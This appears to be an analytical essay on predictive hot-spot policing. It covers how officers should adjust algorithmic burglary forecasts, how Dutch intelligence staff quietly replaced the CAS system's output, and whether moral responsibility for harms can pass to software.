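The Scottish interviews also give examples of what is lost when an event becomes a record. In 2019, emergency call controllers had to start sorting calls into four categories instead of six. One participant said one of the new categories was too broad to show how urgent a call was, so controllers set priorities within it themselves. Another officer recalled that colleagues used to spend two or three hours with a resident whose bin had been stolen and would hear about everything else that was going on, but said they now tick some boxes and leave. Long visits are one way officers acquire craft knowledge, and they also supply details for the database, so cutting them short reduces both.

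### When an officer should defer

Suppose a forecast gives a cell a 2% risk of burglary over the next two weeks. An officer knows that colleagues arrested the area's active burglar yesterday, after the software drew the map. She should lower the figure, but it is unclear by how much.

It is easiest to work this out in odds, the chance that something will happen divided by the chance that it will not. Suppose she judges that the arrest cuts the odds of a burglary to a quarter of what they were:

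Odds before the arrest: 0.02 / 0.98 = 0.0204

Odds after the arrest: 0.0204 × 1/4 = 0.0051

Risk after the arrest: 0.0051 / 1.0051 = about 0.5%

She started from the forecast, which drew on years of records, and used her own knowledge to adjust it for something those records could not yet include. If the patrol was worthwhile only because of the 2% figure, she now has a good reason to go somewhere else.

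However, the factor of a quarter is her own estimate, and in using it she is assuming that this one man was behind about three quarters of the risk. If he was behind only a third of it, the risk would fall only to about 1.3%. It could also rise again if a court released him. An officer who explains her decision afterwards should therefore be able to say why she thought the arrest mattered so much, for example because the man had admitted to most of the recent burglaries there.

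Waiting for the forecast to reflect the arrest might not help. The later version of CAS counted the known suspects who lived near a cell. If the arrested man was not already a known suspect, his arrest could add one to that count and raise the score of the street where he lived, even while he was in custody.

If the officer has no specific information of this kind, she has much less reason to override a well-tested forecast. A street may seem quiet to her only because she was off duty when the burglaries happened. *Place-based Statistical Versus Clinical Predictions of Crime Hot Spots and Harm Locations* (Macbeth and Ariel, 2017) compared maps based on professional judgement in Northern Ireland with a statistical analysis of where crime recurred. The places on the judgement-based maps were nearly always wrong. The study concludes that officers' judgement is better suited to choosing what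 to do in a hot spot than to finding one.

That comparison may be somewhat unfair to the officers, because it would count their choice of a street as a mistake if they knew of serious crime there that nobody reports. But victims usually report burglary, so for that crime the comparison is a good reason to let the forecast choose the cell and let the officer decide whether it needs a patrol, a talk with the residents or a repair to the back gate.

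### Counting the same burglaries twice

Now suppose there has been no arrest. Instead, the officer remembers two burglaries in the cell last week and thinks they should make the odds of another one four times as high. She starts from the 2% on the map and multiplies the odds by four:

0.0204 × 4 = 0.0816, which is a risk of about 7.5%

That answer is right if the forecast did not already include those burglaries. If it did, she has counted them twice, as an officer might on Molenstraat, and the risk is still 2%. She cannot tell from the coloured square which answer is right.

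The date of the last data update would help, because burglaries reported after it cannot be in the forecast. If they were reported before it, she also needs to know whether the model gives extra weight to recent crimes, as CAS and PredPol both did. On an ordinary map of several years of burglaries, last week's two burglaries may barely change the total. *Spatiotemporal crime prediction in Northern Ireland* (2022), a thesis that compared forecasting methods, found that hot-spot maps were the most accurate single method. For burglary and anti-social behaviour, they became more accurate when combined with two other methods, one of which used near repeats. So an officer with only a hot-spot map may be right to add recent burglaries, but an officer with a CAS forecast would probably be counting them twice.

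The two Philadelphia officers who wanted to go back to the scene of the homicide may have been making the same mistake, because HunchLab's forecast might already have included the killing. But if they had heard that the victim's friends were planning revenge, that would have been new information, and a good reason to go there whatever the map showed.

Information from crime reports is the most likely to be in the forecast already. The forecast is much less likely to include an arrest last night, a street closed by roadworks or a warning from a shopkeeper. An officer who cannot find out what went into a forecast can at least consider where her own information came from before she uses it to change the score.

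### Whether forecasts add anything new

Police often object that forecasts repeat what officers already know. A detective inspector who had tried predictive technology for domestic violence told Sandhu and Fussey that her reaction was "we knew that". The head of a digital policing unit was similarly unimpressed when told that shop theft would be concentrated in shopping malls.

Officers already know some of what a forecast shows, especially about where burglaries happen over a long period. McLaughlin, Johnson and colleagues (2007) surveyed officers in three British police areas and found that they had a fairly accurate idea of where burglaries had occurred over the past year. They were less accurate about the past two weeks, perhaps because short-term hot spots move more. This suggests that a forecast would be most useful to officers when it picks up recent changes, although David Marsan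 estimates that these add little to a forecast like PredPol's.

The results from Nottinghamshire are more mixed. In early 1998, 65 officers marked on a map where they thought crime was concentrated. Depending on the station, between 62% and 91% of their marks for home burglary fell inside hot spots that the computer had found, compared with 41% to 60% for vehicle crime. These percentages depend partly on how large the hot spots were. At the station with the 41% result, the vehicle hot spots covered only 6.6% of the area, so about six times as many marks fell inside them as would be expected by chance. At the station with the 60% result, the hot spots covered a quarter of the area, and only 2.4 times as many marks fell inside them as would be expected by chance.

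But the officers also missed many hot spots. At the first station, only 11 marks fell inside the 19 vehicle hot spots, so at least eight had no mark. The survey's design may explain some of the errors. Ratcliffe and McCullagh asked the officers about late 1997 and early 1998 but had to compare their answers with crimes from April 1996 to April 1997.

These surveys tested officers against past crime, but a forecast has to be right about future crime. People who see a pattern on a map can also easily feel that they knew it all along. A fairer test would ask officers to mark the cells where they expected burglaries before they saw the forecast, then compare their choices and the forecast with what happened over the next two weeks. If the officers did as well as the software, the police would have little reason to buy it for patrols in that area, though it might still help a new recruit or a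 manager dividing cars between several areas.

When an officer and a forecast agree, their agreement adds evidence only if she used information the forecast didn't. Suppose she marks Molenstraat before she sees the map, and the map then shows it in red. If she chose the street because a shopkeeper had told her about unreported thefts, she has reason to be more confident, because the forecast was based on different information. But if she chose it because her sergeant had read out the street's burglaries at the morning briefing, her choice and the forecast are based on the same police reports, so their agreement is no more evidence than the reports alone.

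This second kind of agreement is probably common. At one of the Nottinghamshire stations, a sergeant briefed officers by reading out recent crimes and incidents. Officers at all three stations thought their knowledge of crime patterns depended on how the station passed on information. Members of a British intelligence unit told Sandhu and Fussey that software could only repeat what officers had put into it. If staff record every burglary on a large estate at the address of its main entrance, the briefing and the forecast will both point to the entrance, and an officer who compares them will find no sign of a mistake.

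## The staff who turn forecasts into patrol orders

At the Dutch station where Waardenburg did her fieldwork, patrol officers saw a briefing slide rather than the forecasts themselves, so they could not weigh the forecasts against what they knew about the area. An intelligence officer had already chosen which forecasts to pass on, added reasons for them and sometimes added a suspect. By the end of the fieldwork, the intelligence officers were basing their advice on their own analysis rather than on CAS forecasts, and the managers who followed that advice did not know this.

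Waardenburg observed the station's intelligence department, which had about 15 staff, for 565 hours between October 2016 and April 2019. She sat at the next desk while they worked with the map, helped with their database searches and eventually taught new colleagues to use CAS. She also did 33 interviews, 13 of them with police managers. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King*, which she wrote with Marleen Huysman and Anastasia Sergeeva, describes three roles that the intelligence officers took on in turn: messenger, interpreter and curator. CAS had arrived in 2015, before the fieldwork began, so the account of the earliest period relies partly on what staff remembered.

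Before CAS, these staff looked things up in police databases when colleagues asked, and the job had little prestige. *Hotspots and Blind Spots* (Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2018), an interim report on the same fieldwork, quotes an intelligence officer called Ben describing the old department as a "shelter for police officers with back problems or illnesses". Dennis, the lead developer of CAS, doubted that patrol officers would study its output themselves, describing them as "selected for being very eager to act and not very eager to think". The database staff seemed the obvious people to explain the forecasts to patrol officers.

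### Messengers: copying every forecast

Police managers rarely looked at the CAS map. They asked for a weekly overview instead, and the intelligence officers went through the map and typed every forecast into a Word document. Each of four types of crime had on average one time slot and one or two places a day, which came to about 28 time slots and as many as 56 locations a week.

The intelligence officers copied every forecast because they were afraid of leaving out one that later proved right. They also thought the managers would know what to do with the list. One officer, Eva, assumed the managers probably knew what was behind the predictions. The managers did not know, and at least one assumed that the people who understood CAS had thought the advice through. The data scientists expected the intelligence officers to find the causes.

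The managers made little use of the list. One of them, Rudy, said they were quick to ignore predictions that were too broad. But anyone who doubts an entry in a copied list can easily check it against the map. Checking entries became harder once the intelligence officers started to improve the list.

### Interpreters: adding reasons and suspects

The intelligence officers first asked the data scientists why particular cells were red, but the answers did not help them. They then looked for reasons in police files and asked patrol officers. They would print a forecast and ask an officer who knew the area about the locks, street lighting and residents. Their advice therefore included some of the craft knowledge that the software lacked.

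They also asked the managers what they wanted, were told "give us as little as possible", and cut the list to five time slots and two locations. CAS had already narrowed the city to its highest-scoring cells, but a person then chose two locations out of about 56, and that choice had a large effect on where patrols went.

They shortened the list partly by deleting burglary forecasts for places with no burglaries in the previous week. This removed the forecasts most likely to give officers new information. Molenstraat would stay on the list because of burglaries everyone at the station already knew about, while Parkweg, whose score came from other variables, would always be deleted. If CAS then seemed only to repeat recent burglaries, that would be partly because of the deletion rule.

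In November 2017, an intelligence officer called Louisa had four burglary hot spots to choose from, two familiar and two that had never appeared before. She asked Ben, and they picked the new ones because they thought officers would get bored with the same places. Their reason was practical, since a forecast cannot help prevent burglaries if officers ignore it. But an officer sent to one of the new places would have assumed it was on the slide because of its risk.

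The staff also added information to the forecasts they kept. They noted that an area had mainly student houses or outdated locks, or was near a rehabilitation centre for ex-convicts. Rudy told them that the forecasts would start to make sense to managers if they "dared to add suspects". When CAS flagged the same place for weeks, an intelligence officer called Joey checked whether one suspect had been active there throughout, so he could add the suspect's name and photograph.

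### The 47% fall in burglaries

The managers liked the shorter advice. Around the same time, burglaries recorded at the station fell by 47% from the year before, and the station won a national award, the "Harm Alarm", for the largest reduction. In internal messages, the managers gave the algorithm much of the credit.

The study cannot show whether they were right. Waardenburg notes that the fall could have other causes, such as criminals giving up laborious burglaries for cybercrime. Her study had no comparison station, and the way the award worked creates another problem. The station with the largest fall in the country will often be one that had an unusually bad year before. Suppose a station normally has 200 burglaries a year, but has 260 one year and 138 the next. That is a 47% fall, but the second year is only 31% below normal. (These numbers are invented.)

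A better test would have compared stations that had CAS with similar stations that did not yet have it. This was possible for a time, because just over 90 of the country's 168 stations were using CAS by the end of 2017, according to Waardenburg and colleagues. But even a clear result would have reflected the whole process, including the deleted forecasts, the added suspects and the patrols themselves. If burglaries fell because Joey had correctly identified an active burglar, the managers were crediting the wrong part of the process.

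Whether or not the managers were right to credit CAS with success, their belief gave more influence to the intelligence officers, who were about to stop using it. The managers wanted to make crime predictions more central, so they gave these officers about 20 minutes at the start of regular management meetings.

### Curators: replacing the forecast

The intelligence officers still could not find out why CAS flagged a cell. Rick, the head of their department, suggested that they rely on their own expertise, since "human intelligence is by definition smarter than algorithmic systems". They asked the local IT desk for an Excel tool in which they could store police reports, label them and look for patterns. Louisa spent much of one Sunday reading and labelling reports of car burglaries until she saw a connection between them. The tool also calculated the likely times of past crimes by a method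 the staff had chosen and could explain.

The two systems could give very different advice. Waardenburg recorded these times for home burglary:

| Day | CAS | Intelligence officers' tool |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 12:00–16:00 | None |
| Tuesday | None | 13:00–14:00 |
| Thursday | 12:00–16:00 | 11:00–12:00 and 17:00–18:00 |
| Sunday | 00:00–04:00 | 00:00–01:00 |

The times overlap for only one hour in the week, just after midnight on Sunday. A manager following CAS would have sent a car out on Monday afternoon, while one following the spreadsheet would have waited until Tuesday. Waardenburg writes that the tool had no predictive capacity because it showed only past patterns, but staff were making a forecast themselves when they used those patterns to plan the following week's patrols. The study does not report a test of which system was more accurate, so it is unclear whether patrols got better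 or worse advice after the change.

At first, the intelligence officers still checked their conclusions against CAS. Wendy said they already saw the problem and then found that CAS supported their judgement. This check could easily mislead them if they noticed CAS only when its forecasts matched their judgement. Eventually she said, "We don't refer to CAS anymore."

The managers did not notice. Rick told his staff not to tell management which tools they used, because managers only needed a clear recommendation. In meetings, managers looked at their phones while the intelligence officers explained their figures, then usually followed the advice. The presentation shrank to a single slide with a short recommendation and no source, such as advice to test drivers for alcohol and drugs at certain places on weekend nights. Meanwhile, the data scientists believed that the intelligence officers were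 making the CAS predictions meaningful to the police.

Waardenburg followed this change closely at one station, and other stations may have used CAS differently. But near the end of her fieldwork, intelligence officers at the regional and national meetings she attended collectively stressed the need to replace the predictions, so the practice was probably not unique to that station.

### Who answers for the slide

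Suppose a woman on Parkweg complains that police cars have been passing her house for two weeks. The manager who ordered the patrols tells her that the forecasting system, CAS, predicted a high risk of burglary there. He believes this, but CAS had not flagged the street. An intelligence officer chose it after reading old reports. She might then ask how accurate CAS is, or whether it uses data about her household. She could get correct answers to both questions and still not learn why the police were there.

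The manager's explanation of his decision is sincere but false. The intelligence officer could give a true one, but nobody knows to ask her. An outside expert who examined only the software would also miss her part in the decision. If the patrols did harm, the police might correct a model that had not caused it and leave the actual method unchanged.

The causes that staff added create a similar problem. If a slide lists "outdated locks" under "burglary, Thursday afternoon", an officer could easily take the locks to be the reason for the forecast, even though CAS had no information about locks. Someone may have checked the doors or guessed from the age of the houses. An officer who knew it was a guess could look at a few doors and report back, but one who thinks it came from an analysis of three years of data has little reason to check.

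Adding suspects is more serious. In June 2018, CAS forecast a high level of public nuisance during one shift. Louisa found a man in the police databases who could be linked to such nuisance and put him on the briefing slide. Several officers who knew him objected that he was a much "tougher guy" and that it was ridiculous to watch him merely as a nuisance suspect. According to Waardenburg and colleagues, the commander ended the discussion by saying the information came from the intelligence department, so there would "surely be a reasonable link". The officers accepted this.

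The forecast gave no information about this man. The justice minister's assurance that CAS's output never concerned a person can be true of the software, even though officers saw his name on the slide. The police needed evidence about him to justify watching him, and the officers who knew him were well placed to question that evidence. The commander instead relied on the reputation of a department that took no part in the discussion.

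That reputation came partly from the algorithm. Neighbourhood officers used to write the to-do lists that guided patrol work during the week, but managers gradually took over the lists and used the intelligence officers as their main source. Harry, a police officer, said a local officer was "somehow subjective and has his own agenda", and he thought the data might point somewhere else. But the advice he preferred also depended on personal choices, including Louisa and Ben's attempt to keep officers interested. The police had introduced CAS partly to replace gut feeling with decisions based on data. The intelligence officers in the back office still relied partly on gut feeling, but patrol officers could no longer recognise it.

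### Operators in Germany and Switzerland

Staff can check a forecast without replacing it. *Criminal Futures* (Egbert and Leese, 2021), a book based on three years of field research with German and Swiss police, describes operators who approved or rejected each alert before it could go to a patrol. Several of the forces used PRECOBS, software that looks for burglaries likely to be followed by others nearby. It is meant to catch professional burglars who return to an area within days.

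On a Monday morning in 2016, a Swiss officer loaded the weekend's burglaries into PRECOBS and went through the alerts. He rejected one because the break-in seemed to stem from a dispute between former partners, which would not make other burglaries nearby more likely. He approved the rest and wrote a short memo for each, with a map and recommended measures.

Other operators gave similar examples. A person who breaks into an empty flat to sleep there is not starting a series of burglaries, and someone who takes only a television after a break-up probably is not either. An operator who knows such details can see that the software's assumption about professional burglars does not apply.

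PRECOBS made it easier than CAS did for operators to reject an alert for a reason connected to how the software had produced it. Its screen marked missing information in yellow, features that supported an alert in blue and features that counted against it in magenta. Maya and Fred had wanted something like this from CAS. Operators did not need advanced statistics to use PRECOBS, and those Egbert and Leese studied typically had two days of training from the manufacturer.

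The forces could have automated the whole process but chose not to. Staff distrusted the crime data, which often changed as an investigation went on, and one interviewee said he would never trust a machine completely. Egbert and Leese add that the police needed to retrace their decisions so they could justify what they did on the street.

This control also had limits. One analyst had 20 active alerts at once, far more than patrols could cover. He had no criteria for ranking them, so he chose some at random and postponed the rest. A resident who learned that a person had reviewed the alert for her street would probably not expect the choice to have been random.

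Some operators changed the software's settings to produce fewer alerts because they knew their colleagues could not respond to every one. There may be no better option when patrol cars are short. But the alerts prevented by the new settings never appear, so they don't leave the kind of record that rejecting an alert can, which someone might question later. If the settings change in March and a home on an unpatrolled street is burgled in April, the map will not show that the old settings would have flagged the street.

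The examples also come mostly from the operators, who naturally remember cases in which the software missed something obvious. A force could test their judgement by counting burglaries near rejected alerts over the following week. Since no extra patrols went there, the count would show fairly directly whether the operators were right to expect no further burglaries. Approved alerts are harder to check because the patrols may have prevented burglaries.

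### Whether intermediaries restore judgement or hide it

The case that these staff restore accountability is strong in some respects. An intelligence officer can update a forecast from police files, ask officers about the street and drop forecasts that make no sense. When the Dutch staff replaced CAS with their own tool, they could also explain the times it produced, which they could not do for CAS. If someone had asked Louisa why she recommended a certain hour, she could have opened the reports and shown how she chose it.

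Waardenburg and colleagues found that the more work intelligence officers put into making the output usable, the more patrol officers believed the algorithm was superior. The patrol officers saw a clear recommendation but not the doubts, deletions and guesses behind it. The interim report warns that the new role may hide the human part of the process even further.

Having a person involved therefore does little to ensure accountability. Kaufmann (2019), in *Who connects the dots?*, studied seven prediction programs and interviewed 11 people, including developers and police staff. She argues that people and software produce predictions together, because both shape them from the choice of data onwards. When she asked one interviewee whether people would be out of the loop, the interviewee replied that "someone needs to push that 'On' button." The Dutch staff did far more than that, but a manager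 who thinks they are only passing on forecasts has no reason to question their judgement.

The Dutch evidence suggests that intermediaries can restore judgement and hide it at the same time. The intelligence officers increasingly used their own judgement, but most of the people who relied on their advice took it for the output of an algorithm. The opacity of CAS explains why the officers wanted a different tool, but not Rick's decision to keep the change from their managers.

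Waardenburg recommends clear limits and close monitoring for staff who translate forecasts, so that they do not end up substituting their own. Patrol orders attributed to the software would then be based on its forecasts. But a strict ban on substitution could push staff back to copying lists that nobody uses, or make them pass on a forecast they have good reason to reject. It might be better to let them overrule the software and require them to record when they do.

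The note could be a short record of the original forecast and anything the intelligence officer removed or added, with her reason. A separate line could name any suspect and give the evidence against him. Managers who look at their phones during the presentation might never read the note, but it would still be there if a resident complained later. It would also help the officers at the briefing. If the slide had shown that Louisa picked the man from a database herself, the officers who knew him could have asked her why, and the commander could not have assumed that someone else had already checked.

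## Whether responsibility can pass to an algorithm

An officer goes to Parkweg on a Thursday afternoon because a briefing slide lists it as a likely place for burglary, based on the software's forecast. She sees a man lifting a bag of tools out of a van and stops him, mainly because the software's map shows the street in red. He objects and turns to leave, she grabs his arm, and his wrist breaks. He is a plasterer who has worked at number 14 all week. When his lawyer asks why she stopped him, she answers that the algorithm had flagged the street.

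Her answer may be true. Whether it excuses her depends on the kind of responsibility the lawyer is asking about.

### Cause, role, blame and liability

Causal responsibility means having helped to bring something about. If the cell had not been red, the officer would have been somewhere else, so the forecast is one of the causes of the broken wrist. The van and the burglary reports behind the forecast are also causes. Calling them causes involves no moral judgement, since an icy pavement can also cause a broken wrist.

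Role responsibility means the duties that come with a job. The officer must have adequate grounds before she stops anyone. Her manager must decide sensibly where patrols go, and the data scientists must test their model. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, distinguish having a task from having an obligation to see that someone does it properly. The police can give software the task of ranking map cells, but people keep the obligation to check that the ranking is good enough.

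An officer deserves moral blame if she acted wrongly and has no good excuse, such as ignorance she could not have avoided or a lack of control. Causing the outcome or having a job that covers it is not enough.

Legal liability is a duty the law imposes, such as a duty to pay an injured person's medical costs. It can fall on someone who did nothing wrong. Under vicarious liability, an employer may have to pay for an employee's mistake even if its managers did everything right. Software cannot pay anyone because it owns nothing.

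The officer has therefore explained what caused the stop without addressing whether she is to blame for it. To be excused, she would have to show that the forecast took away her control over the stop or left her unable to see that it might be wrong.

### The responsibility-gap argument

Some philosophers think that machines can produce exactly this kind of excuse for everyone involved. A responsibility gap is a harm for which someone seems to deserve blame although no one meets the conditions for it. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn would cause such harms, and Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, raised the same problem for autonomous weapons. Applied to a hot-spot forecast, the argument runs as follows:

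1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. The officer cannot assess the forecast, so she cannot foresee that it will mislead her.
3. The developer cannot foresee the particular error.
4. Software cannot deserve blame.
5. So nobody deserves blame for the harm.

Matthias illustrates the first premise with a NASA technician who steers a vehicle on Mars from Earth. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm blocks the view, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody blames the technician, because he had too little control. Matthias then imagines a vehicle that learns from its own video images which ground is easy to cross. If this vehicle drives into a hole, the technician gave no command, and the programmer can point out that the decision rested on data the vehicle had collected after landing.

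In his military version, Sparrow also considers the commanding officer. He accepts that an army could hold the commander responsible, but only by sometimes blaming commanders for "actions over which they had no control" (quoted in Danaher 2017, *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*). He concludes that armies should not use such weapons. Matthias thinks society is unlikely to give up learning machines, so it will have to face the gap.

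The argument works by elimination, so it fails if the list leaves out anyone who had enough control and foresight. The police version above leaves out the commander who bought the software. It also treats going to Parkweg and stopping the plasterer as one decision.

### What the officer could control

The second premise is often true. According to *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*, the sociologist Sarah Brayne spent time with Los Angeles officers who used forecasting software, and most admitted they did not understand how or why the algorithm worked. But these officers knew they did not understand it. An officer with an unexplained forecast is much like one with an anonymous tip that gives no details. Either can reasonably drive over and look, but neither has an excuse for treating the forecast or tip as evidence against whoever happens to be there.

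The stop caused the plasterer's injury, and the officer could control the stop whatever she thought of the forecast. Matthias discusses a machine that diagnoses lung cancer from biopsy images in rural areas without an experienced pathologist. The clinic needs the machine because nobody there can check the result. The officer on Parkweg, by contrast, was standing in front of the man and could have watched for a minute, asked him whose house he was working on, or rung the bell at number 14.

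Her excuse would be better if a colleague had misled her. Suppose the slide had also shown the plasterer's photograph and labeled him an active burglar. She would then have had a reason to stop him, though not necessarily to grab his arm. Much of the responsibility for the stop would pass to the colleague who had added the photograph without checking it, and none would pass to the algorithm.

An officer's responsibility also depends on her orders. An officer whose manager assigns her to a cell for a whole shift has less control over where she is than one who sees a notice at a briefing, though both still choose whom to stop.

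### What the developer could foresee

For the third premise, Matthias uses the example of elevators that learn the traffic patterns in a tall building. One leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the elevator had changed its own settings since installation. The CAS model also changed with each update, so no developer could have known months earlier that Parkweg would be red on that Thursday.

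People can deserve blame for harm without foreseeing its details. A company that knows one in a thousand of its ladders will snap is at fault for selling them without a warning, even though it cannot tell who will be hurt. Similarly, a developer who knows that most flagged cells have no burglary in a given fortnight can foresee that officers will often meet innocent people there, and that some officers will suspect them because the cell was flagged.

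Matthias allows for something like this. He says in a footnote that the elevator company might be responsible for selling such elevators if its manual did not properly describe the dangers. He also says the programmers of the cancer machine deliberately made it more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss a tumour. They could not foresee which healthy patient would get a frightening result, but they had decided that most errors would affect healthy patients.

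If the police colour more cells on the forecast map, fewer burglaries happen outside the coloured cells, but more residents live with patrols they do not need. Whoever sets the threshold decides how to divide the errors between burglary victims and these residents, and can know this when setting it.

Matthias contrasts neural networks, whose stored information nobody can read directly, with older programs built from explicit rules that people can inspect and correct. The regression version of CAS is closer to the older programs, so its developers cannot claim that nobody could understand it. Once intelligence officers had asked for reasons and received none, the developers could have foreseen that staff would start to guess, even if they could not have foreseen the plasterer.

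A developer's responsibility has limits, however. A data scientist who publishes the error rates and warns the police that a red cell on the map is not evidence about anyone in it has done most of what anyone could reasonably ask of her, even if the force ignores the warning.

### What the commander chose

A police commander can control much of a forecast's effect without knowing how any cell on the map got its score. *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing* describes several choices that police forces make before an officer sees a map.

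Police departments choose which forecasting product to use, and that choice influences how they respond. A PredPol forecast naturally leads to sending a patrol, whereas a system that linked car theft to poor street lighting would give police a reason to call the public works department.

Police forces choose which crimes to forecast. Los Angeles used PredPol to forecast car theft and theft from cars. Forces mostly apply such software to street crime rather than white-collar crime, which can draw police attention towards the offences that poorer people more often commit.

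Police then choose which decisions to use the forecast for. A commander can use it to divide officers between districts, or only to pick blocks within a district chosen on other grounds. The paper argues that dividing officers between districts this way is more likely to target minority neighbourhoods with a history of heavy policing.

A commander also controls how much she finds out about whether the patrols work. Almost ten years into the Los Angeles police programme, the inspector general who oversees the force found that officers had not consistently recorded how long they spent in the flagged zones. A commander in that position may honestly not know whether the patrols do any good, but that is a poor excuse because she could easily have had someone keep proper records.

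Sparrow's worry about blaming commanders unfairly has less force here than on a battlefield. An autonomous weapon chooses its target after the commander has sent it out, whereas on Parkweg a trained officer chose the plasterer. Some philosophers reject the worry even for weapons. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command already provides a way to determine who is responsible, and Johannes Himmelreich argues that commanders can have enough control to be responsible for what such weapons do.

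Police forces also have ranks, so part of this reply applies to them. But a software company's engineers are outside the police chain of command, and a police manager may know very little about how an intelligence officer prepares a slide. At the Dutch station, managers did not know that their staff had stopped using CAS. They were responsible for failing to ask where the advice came from, which is different from approving the new method.

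Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of high standing agrees in advance to answer for what autonomous weapons do. A police chief could sign a similar agreement before buying forecasting software. Someone stopped because of a forecast would then know whom to approach, and the chief would have a strong motive to test the software first. Signing would make her answerable for such stops, but she would not deserve blame for one she had taken every reasonable step to prevent.

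That leaves the fourth premise, which seems right. A formula doesn't understand what a broken wrist is, and nobody can make it regret one. The police can correct the formula or stop using it, but neither amounts to blaming it.

The argument therefore fails in the plasterer's case. The officer deserves most of the blame, because she stopped and grabbed a man without adequate grounds. The commander and the developers may deserve some if they showed officers red squares without explaining how little a red square indicates about the people in it.

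### Whether any gap remains

Daniel Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020) and denies that technology creates such gaps at all. He argues that moral responsibility is flexible enough to deal with new technologies. The plasterer's case partly supports him, since ordinary questions about what each person knew and could have done were enough to assign blame. But a particular police force may still make no effort to adapt how it holds people responsible.

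A milder reply is that some harms will have nobody to blame, and that this is nothing new. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) discusses a version by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller. Bridges occasionally collapse even though the builders took every reasonable precaution. Society accepts this if the risk is as low as engineers can make it and no one bears an unfair share. Suppose the officer had seen the plasterer, who was locked out, climb through a window. When she politely stopped him, he stepped back, tripped over the kerb and broke his wrist. If everyone involved with the forecast had also taken reasonable care, nobody would deserve blame, and the same could have happened without any software.

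Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that people sometimes have to accept such harms. But they object that the reply depends on already knowing what counts as reasonable care, which is the hardest question. Builders have established standards for bridges, but it is much less clear how accurate a forecast should be before the police act on it, or how often they should retest it. If a commander and a developer can both plausibly claim to have met whatever standard existed, it is hard to blame either for a badly tested system.

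Blame is also only one of the things that can go missing. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four gaps, and they point out that systems which do not learn can cause them too:

| Gap | What is missing | Example on Parkweg |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame for the harm | Everyone took reasonable care, and the plasterer still broke his wrist |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their actions to each other | The officer cannot tell the plasterer why she was on that street |
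| Public accountability | A public body's ability to explain its decisions to those entitled to question it | The force cannot tell a complaints body why it kept sending patrols |
| Active responsibility | The awareness, ability or motivation to prevent harm | A data scientist does not think about how officers will use a red cell |

The culpability gap is rare in hot-spot policing because people make many choices between the data and the stop. The other three gaps are much more common. For example, the plasterer could win his complaint against the officer without ever learning why police cars keep passing number 14.

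In discussing moral accountability, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who cannot explain a computer's diagnosis to her patient. A patrol officer who is told where to go but not why has the same difficulty. She can explain why she grabbed the plasterer's arm, but the only reason she can give for being on Parkweg is that it was on the slide.

The gap in public accountability exists partly because digital systems in many public agencies have moved discretion from staff who meet citizens to programmers and data analysts, whose work the public rarely sees. The Dutch intelligence officers who shortened the list of locations had this kind of discretion, and residents would not have known to ask them about it.

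Gaps in active responsibility can arise when people do not realise they have a duty, or when they realise it but cannot fulfil it. The Dutch data scientists who saw no need to give intelligence officers reasons apparently did not think they had a duty to explain the maps. A patrol officer with ten emergency calls waiting may know she should question a forecast but have no time to do so.

None of these three gaps shows that responsibility has passed to the software. They arise because people have organized their work in a way that makes explanations hard to give, and most of those people could organize it differently.

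### Many hands and the moral crumple zone

It is harder to say who is responsible for a harm that builds up slowly than for a broken wrist. Suppose that over two months, three officers each stop the same teenager on Parkweg once, and he now crosses the road whenever he sees a police car. An officer had recorded some scratches around a lock as an attempted burglary. A data scientist had included a variable that raised the street's score. An intelligence officer had kept Parkweg on the slide because she thought her colleagues were bored with the usual places. A manager had approved the patrols, and each of the three officers thought a single short stop was justified.

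Political theorists use the term "problem of many hands" for cases where many people each contribute a little to a result and nobody seems responsible for it. The idea dates from around 1980 and originally concerned officials in large organisations. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that AI makes the problem worse, because data now pass through more organisations and people alter the data along the way.

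The phrase covers situations that call for different responses. If an officer invented her reason for one of the stops, she deserves blame for it, and investigators only have to find her. If all seven people were slightly careless, each deserves a little blame, although this can seem far too little for what happened to the boy. If all of them acted reasonably, none deserves blame for their own contribution. Even then, someone may be at fault for how the work was organised, because nobody had the job of noticing that the police had stopped the same boy three times, and a senior manager could have assigned it.

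The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes almost the opposite danger, which she calls a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. In a moral crumple zone, the person closest to an accident absorbs the blame, even if that person had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

For a bachelor's thesis, *The Numbers Tell the Story*, Kim (2019) interviewed data scientists in Chicago who worked on predictive policing, including the scoring of individuals. They freely acknowledged that their tools could worsen the over-policing of Black and brown neighbourhoods, but they held police officers solely responsible for biased outcomes and described their own work as "back-end". The interviews show how these developers wanted to divide responsibility, but not that any officer took the blame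 for a developer's mistake.

The two diagnoses lead to different expectations about what follows a complaint. If the problem is one of many hands, offices pass the complaint along and none accepts it, but if the patrol officer is a moral crumple zone, the force disciplines the officer and leaves the software unchanged. Either can happen in the same force, depending on the harm.

The officer who broke the plasterer's wrist had plenty of control over the stop, so blaming her for it would not make her a crumple zone. She would become one if the force also blamed her for the weeks of needless patrols on Parkweg. The third officer to stop the teenager would be a clearer case if the force punished her for all three stops, because she did not know about the first two and only someone more senior could have seen the pattern.

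Organisations can also use software to deflect blame from everyone. Lima and colleagues cite the term "agency laundering" for this and give the example of Facebook, which blamed its algorithm for creating antisemitic categories for advertisers. A police force could do much the same by saying an algorithm chose Parkweg.

### Whom people blame in experiments

Researchers have tested how people assign responsibility when an algorithm takes part in a decision. Their results help predict whether an excuse such as the officer's will persuade anyone, but they cannot show who deserves blame, because a majority can blame the wrong person.

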